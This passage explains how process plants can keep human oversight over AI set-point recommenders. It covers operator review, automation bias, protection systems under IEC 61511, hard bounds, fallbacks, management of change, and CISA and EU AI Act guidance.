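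Most of these participants were not working operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a similar experiment with four groups of 23 people, who were mainly master's students and had a mean age of 25. The experiments also tested responses to faults, where the screens usually showed enough information to find the right answer. The screens give no such information about an unmeasured limit, so even attentive operators could miss the danger unless they know the plant well.

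A company can use a training simulator to measure how often its operators catch bad recommendations, by including a few that engineers know to be wrong. At least one should pass every check on the screen, so that the only clue is in the maintenance log or the shift handover. Bainbridge warned against making a real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it, but a simulator avoids that problem. If operators catch 16 of 20 bad recommendations, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

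### What a recommendation should show

The display should help operators look for what the recommender can't check. This illustrative example is for a refinery column.

| Item | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Raise the gas-oil temperature from 636°F to 644°F over two hours |
| Expected gain | $3,000 a day, probably between $1,000 and $5,000 |
| Limits checked | Column pressure, 4% below its limit; furnace tubes, 12°F below theirs |
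| Limits not checked | Corrosion in the gas-oil line, with no continuous reading and the last measurement 14 months ago |
| Departure from tested operation | 4°F above the highest tested temperature, and 11°F above the temperature at the last inspection |
| How to reverse it | Return to 636°F, which takes about an hour; lost metal does not come back |

The unchecked limits come from the plant's hazard reviews, which cannot identify every danger, so the row listing them can never be complete. The row on tested operation partly makes up for this by showing the operator when conditions are unfamiliar, even if nobody has identified the danger. The last row separates the setting from the damage because the damage may be permanent even though an operator can reverse the setting.

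In *Bots and Brains*, a presentation on AI and process safety, Craig recommends that systems also show how confident they are. This confidence figure is useful if it is labelled precisely. It doesn't account for dangers missing from the model, so the screen should read "confidence in the predicted gain" rather than "confidence in this recommendation".

The decision aid in the formaldehyde experiment checked one model against another, which is worth copying. A learning program calculated an exact value for the controller, and a separate model based on expert knowledge and physical equations gave a range. If the value was outside the range, the screen showed only the procedure and the range. Operators at a real plant should also see that the two models disagreed, since that is a reason to be careful.

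Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. If a recommender proposes changing 40 settings at once, the operator can judge only the total effect. It may be worth giving up some profit to have it propose two or three related changes at a time, with a reason for each.

The number of recommendations matters as much as their layout. Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, advises giving reviewers manageable workloads and the evidence behind each warning. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes, including a look at the maintenance log and a call to someone near the equipment. One recommendation every five minutes would mean 144 in a 12-hour shift and 24 hours of checking, while three in a shift would take half an hour to check.

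### Why refusals need reasons

An operator's refusal of a recommended change can reveal an unwritten limit only if the operator records the reason. Operators who have a bad feeling about a change but can't explain it should be able to record that too.

Refusing a recommendation must not take much longer than accepting it, or tired operators will accept to avoid filling in a form. An operator who refuses can enter a few words immediately and give the details to an engineer later. The engineer should also ask operators to explain a random sample of accepted recommendations, because an operator who cannot explain an acceptance may not have checked anything.

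Managers can spoil these records by setting a target acceptance rate. They may want one because a recommender is useless if operators ignore it. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are dangerous, and operators refuse 8 of the dangerous ones and 99 of the others. The acceptance rate is 89.3%. If managers demand 98%, the operators can refuse only 20 recommendations instead of 107. If they reduce both kinds of refusal in the same proportion, they will stop only one or two of the dangerous recommendations. They can't drop only the 99 needless refusals, because they don't know which those are.

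Blame has a similar effect. Daeunert, a former safety manager in air traffic control, describes the problem in *Staying on Top of Automation* (2024). If an operator follows bad advice, managers ask why the operator's training and experience didn't prevent it. If the operator refuses the advice and something goes wrong, they ask why the operator ignored an expensive system. Daeunert also warns that people stop reporting a fault when nobody responds, and that the people responsible for fixing it then believe it is gone.

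The plant should have a written rule that protects operators who refuse a recommendation in good faith. An engineer should answer every refusal, even if the answer is that the recommendation was sound. Managers can track the money earned, the number of refusals with a useful reason, and how long engineers take to answer refusals.

### The dispute over closed loop

Some suppliers argue that relying on human review is the problem. Imubit's marketing article *Top Chemical Process Safety Gains From Closed Loop Optimization* describes human error as the main cause of industrial accidents and closed-loop control as protection against it. Its example is a reactor that starts to overheat at night while two other units need attention. The software cuts the feed and increases the cooling before the alarm sounds. Imubit also argues that steadier temperatures and pressures reduce wear on equipment. The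 article contains no measurements to support these claims.

Many process-safety specialists are more cautious. Craig accepts that automating a task can remove a chance of error, but she lists over-reliance, declining skill and loss of operator judgment in complex situations among the risks. Sutton (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety* that process safety is "not solved by data alone" and prefers AI that informs people to AI that replaces them. Researchers quoted in Texas A&M University's *Artificial + human intelligence merge in the world of process safety systems* also want AI to work alongside people, but they note that people bring biased judgment and mistaken feedback.

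Imubit's claim about human error is plausible for quick, routine corrections, because software doesn't get tired or forget a reactor while dealing with a pump. But closed-loop control wouldn't have prevented the accidents described earlier. At Richmond the failures were in inspection and management, and at Sayano-Shushenskaya an automatic regulator was already setting the turbine's load. Closed-loop control also transfers some decisions from operators to the people who write limits and maintain sensors, who make mistakes too.

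Steady operation reduces fatigue from repeated heating and cooling, but it does not reduce corrosion at a constant high temperature, and an optimizer may hold the plant steadily at a limit. In the cooling-plant trial, the learning system kept readings within their limits about as often as the old controller did. Bainbridge noted that control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a heat exchanger slowly fouls, the controller opens the steam valve a little further each week and keeps the temperature on target until the valve is fully open. Operators should therefore watch the valve position as well as the temperature.

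Closed loop does take individual decisions away from people, as the specialists say, but keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person uses their own judgment. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students worked either by hand or with one of three aids. One aid gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated one carried out the actions after the student approved them. Automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did, so advisory mode has the problem too. Advisory mode also takes effort, as Google's data-centre operators found.

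Evidence on lost skill is mixed. Students who had used the most automated aid had more trouble returning to manual control. But Manzey and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people with the most automated aid did better after it broke down, apparently because they had spent more time checking it. Differences in time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret. Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade is convincing, but neither experiment lasted long enough to show how fast they fade in an operator who rarely controls a plant by hand for five years.

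Closed-loop control suits a setting whose harmful effects appear quickly on a reliable sensor and disappear when the setting returns to its old value. Fan speed in a cooling plant is a good candidate. A person should approve any change that takes the plant outside its tested range or could speed up slow damage. It often makes more sense for that person to approve a range than each move, because a corrosion engineer can spend an afternoon deciding whether a line may run 10 degrees hotter, which a control-room operator can't do during a night shift.

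### A separate protection system

Some safeguards work even when an operator accepts bad advice. The strongest is the separate protection system, which is covered in the process industries by the international standard IEC 61511. Each protective function has a sensor, a logic unit that triggers the response, and a device such as a valve that makes the plant safe. Engineers estimate how much the function must reduce the risk and choose its safety integrity level accordingly.

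| Safety integrity level | Average chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

A protection system spends most of its life waiting, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. If dangerous hidden faults occur at a rate $\lambda$ and staff test the system at intervals of $T$, a fault has existed for half an interval on average when they find it. For a simple system, the average chance of failure when needed is therefore about

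$$P \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

With one such fault every 50 years and a test every year, $P$ is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1%. If the plant needs the protection $D$ times a year, the yearly accident rate is roughly $D \times P$.

This means a recommender can make accidents more frequent even when the protection system works as designed. Suppose the plant used to reach the shutdown limit once in 20 years. If the protection system has a 1% chance of failing each time, that gives one accident in 2,000 years. If an optimizer saves money by running closer to the limit, and the plant then reaches it every 2 years, the rate rises to one accident in 200 years. Engineers should estimate this effect before they let the optimizer use up a margin, and count shutdowns and near-shutdowns afterwards. Testing the protection system twice as often would halve $P$, which offsets only part of the tenfold increase.

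IEC 61511 also calls for enough separation that a failure in the normal controls does not disable the protection. A recommender must therefore have no way to change shutdown limits, alarm thresholds or bypasses. The protection system needs its own sensor too. If it and the recommender share a thermometer that reads 10 degrees low, an overheated reactor can appear safe to both.

Even a perfect high-pressure shutdown would not have saved the pipe at Richmond, because corrosion had made the pipe too weak for ordinary pressure.

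### Hard bounds and a proven fallback

Engineers should also set hard bounds on each set point in the ordinary control system, where the recommender can't alter them. The bounds can cover the value and how fast it changes. They protect against software faults and corrupted messages as well as bad advice. Under IEC 61511, a company can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a layer of protection in the ordinary control system, so such bounds can't replace a separate shutdown system.

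The control system should reject a whole recommendation if any part of it is out of bounds. Suppose a recommender proposes more fuel and more air for a furnace, and only the air exceeds its bound. If the control system reduces the air to its bound but accepts the full fuel increase, the furnace may end up with unburnt fuel, a danger that the original proposal did not pose.

When an optimizer keeps recommending settings at a bound, managers will see every day how much profit the bound costs them, but not the protection it gives. The person who can widen the bound should therefore be a safety engineer who is not accountable for the recommender's profits.

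When the recommender stops, something else has to run the plant. In their guidance on AI in industrial control, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to have a mechanism that returns control to conventional automation or to people, and to decide in advance which failures trigger it. The cooling plants had a switch for this and a tuned controller to take over. Disconnecting the recommender is not enough, because ordinary controllers will keep holding the last set point it sent, even if that set point caused the problem. The fallback needs its own tested set points and a safe rate for moving to them.

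A fallback that nobody uses may not work when the plant needs it. After a year of new operating conditions, the old controller's tuning may no longer suit the plant. Running the plant without the recommender for one scheduled shift a month would test the controller and give operators practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. Daeunert recommends regular work without the automation, since people can recognize its mistakes only if they know how the original system behaves.

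Operators must also notice the handover. CISA and ASD's ACSC want AI systems to fail gracefully, without disrupting critical operations, while Bainbridge argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. A plant can do both if the fallback takes over smoothly and the operator gets a clear alarm showing that the recommender has stopped and why.

### Small moves and management of change

In the United States, 29 CFR 1910.119 requires plants that hold large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to have a written procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before making a change, the company must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who must authorize it. The company must also inform and train affected workers before the changed process starts up. A replacement in kind,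 which meets the same design specification as the old part, is exempt.

Installing a recommender at such a plant should go through this review, since it changes how people operate the process. Shah likewise recommends treating AI deployment as a change, with a hazard assessment and consultation with workers before and after launch. However, the rule's non-binding guidance lets operators adjust the plant within established limits and calls for a review when operation goes outside them. Most of the recommender's later moves can therefore go unreviewed, even if many small moves inside the limits together create conditions that the original hazard study never considered.

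Suppose the approved range for a temperature is 600°F to 650°F and the plant runs at 605°F. A recommender that raises it by 0.2°F a day will reach 650°F in 225 days without triggering a review. Sulfur rose gradually in the same way at Richmond, and an optimizer could cause a similar unreviewed increase much faster.

A company can close the gap by adding its own rule that, like a step cap, measures change from a fixed reference. It could start a review whenever the past week's average setting is more than 10 degrees from its value at the last review. The plant in the example would then be reviewed after about 50 days.

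CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that operators and engineers could put advisory systems' recommendations through the existing change process. Fully reviewing each one would be unworkable at a plant that receives several per shift, and reviewers would soon approve them by habit. Requiring full review only when the total change exceeds a threshold saves reviewers' attention for the changes that matter.

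Some software changes need a review even when the plant's equipment stays the same. A retrained model may meet the same software specification as the old one and still produce different set points, so a company should not treat it as a replacement in kind. Changing a price in the optimizer's objective can alter the set points just as much. In the earlier example with two settings, $a$ earns 10 and $b$ earns 6. If the price of the product made with $b$ rose enough for $b$ to earn 11, the unrestricted optimizer would switch from (10, 0) to (0, 10).

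### Official guidance and EU law

CISA and ASD's ACSC published their voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025 with seven other agencies, from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also recommends recording AI decisions separately from those of people and other machines, and teaching operators to check AI output by other means, including their own senses. The agencies believe large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these plants.

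The agencies acknowledge two gaps that matter for recommenders. Existing AI standards mostly address office computing instead of industrial control, and it is still unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for plants. The agencies also note that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in data and that capturing them takes operators' expertise, but their guidance gives no procedure for finding unmeasured limits.

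The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems apply to safety components used to run the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. They also apply to AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, if the product needs an independent assessment.

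It is unclear whether a recommender counts as a safety component under the Act. A recommender that chooses settings at a power station could endanger people if it failed, which fits the definition. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect that infrastructure, so a system used only to improve efficiency may not qualify. Refineries and chemical works are not on the infrastructure list, so a recommender there is likely to be covered only as part of a regulated product.

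For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires human overseers to be aware of automation bias and able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. The Act originally set the rules to start in August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so companies need to check which dates are in force.

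The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires independent assessment of safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and can change their behaviour over time. A company can avoid that requirement by keeping its recommender out of every safety function, which is sensible anyway. But the recommender could still push the plant towards its limits and make the protection system act more often.
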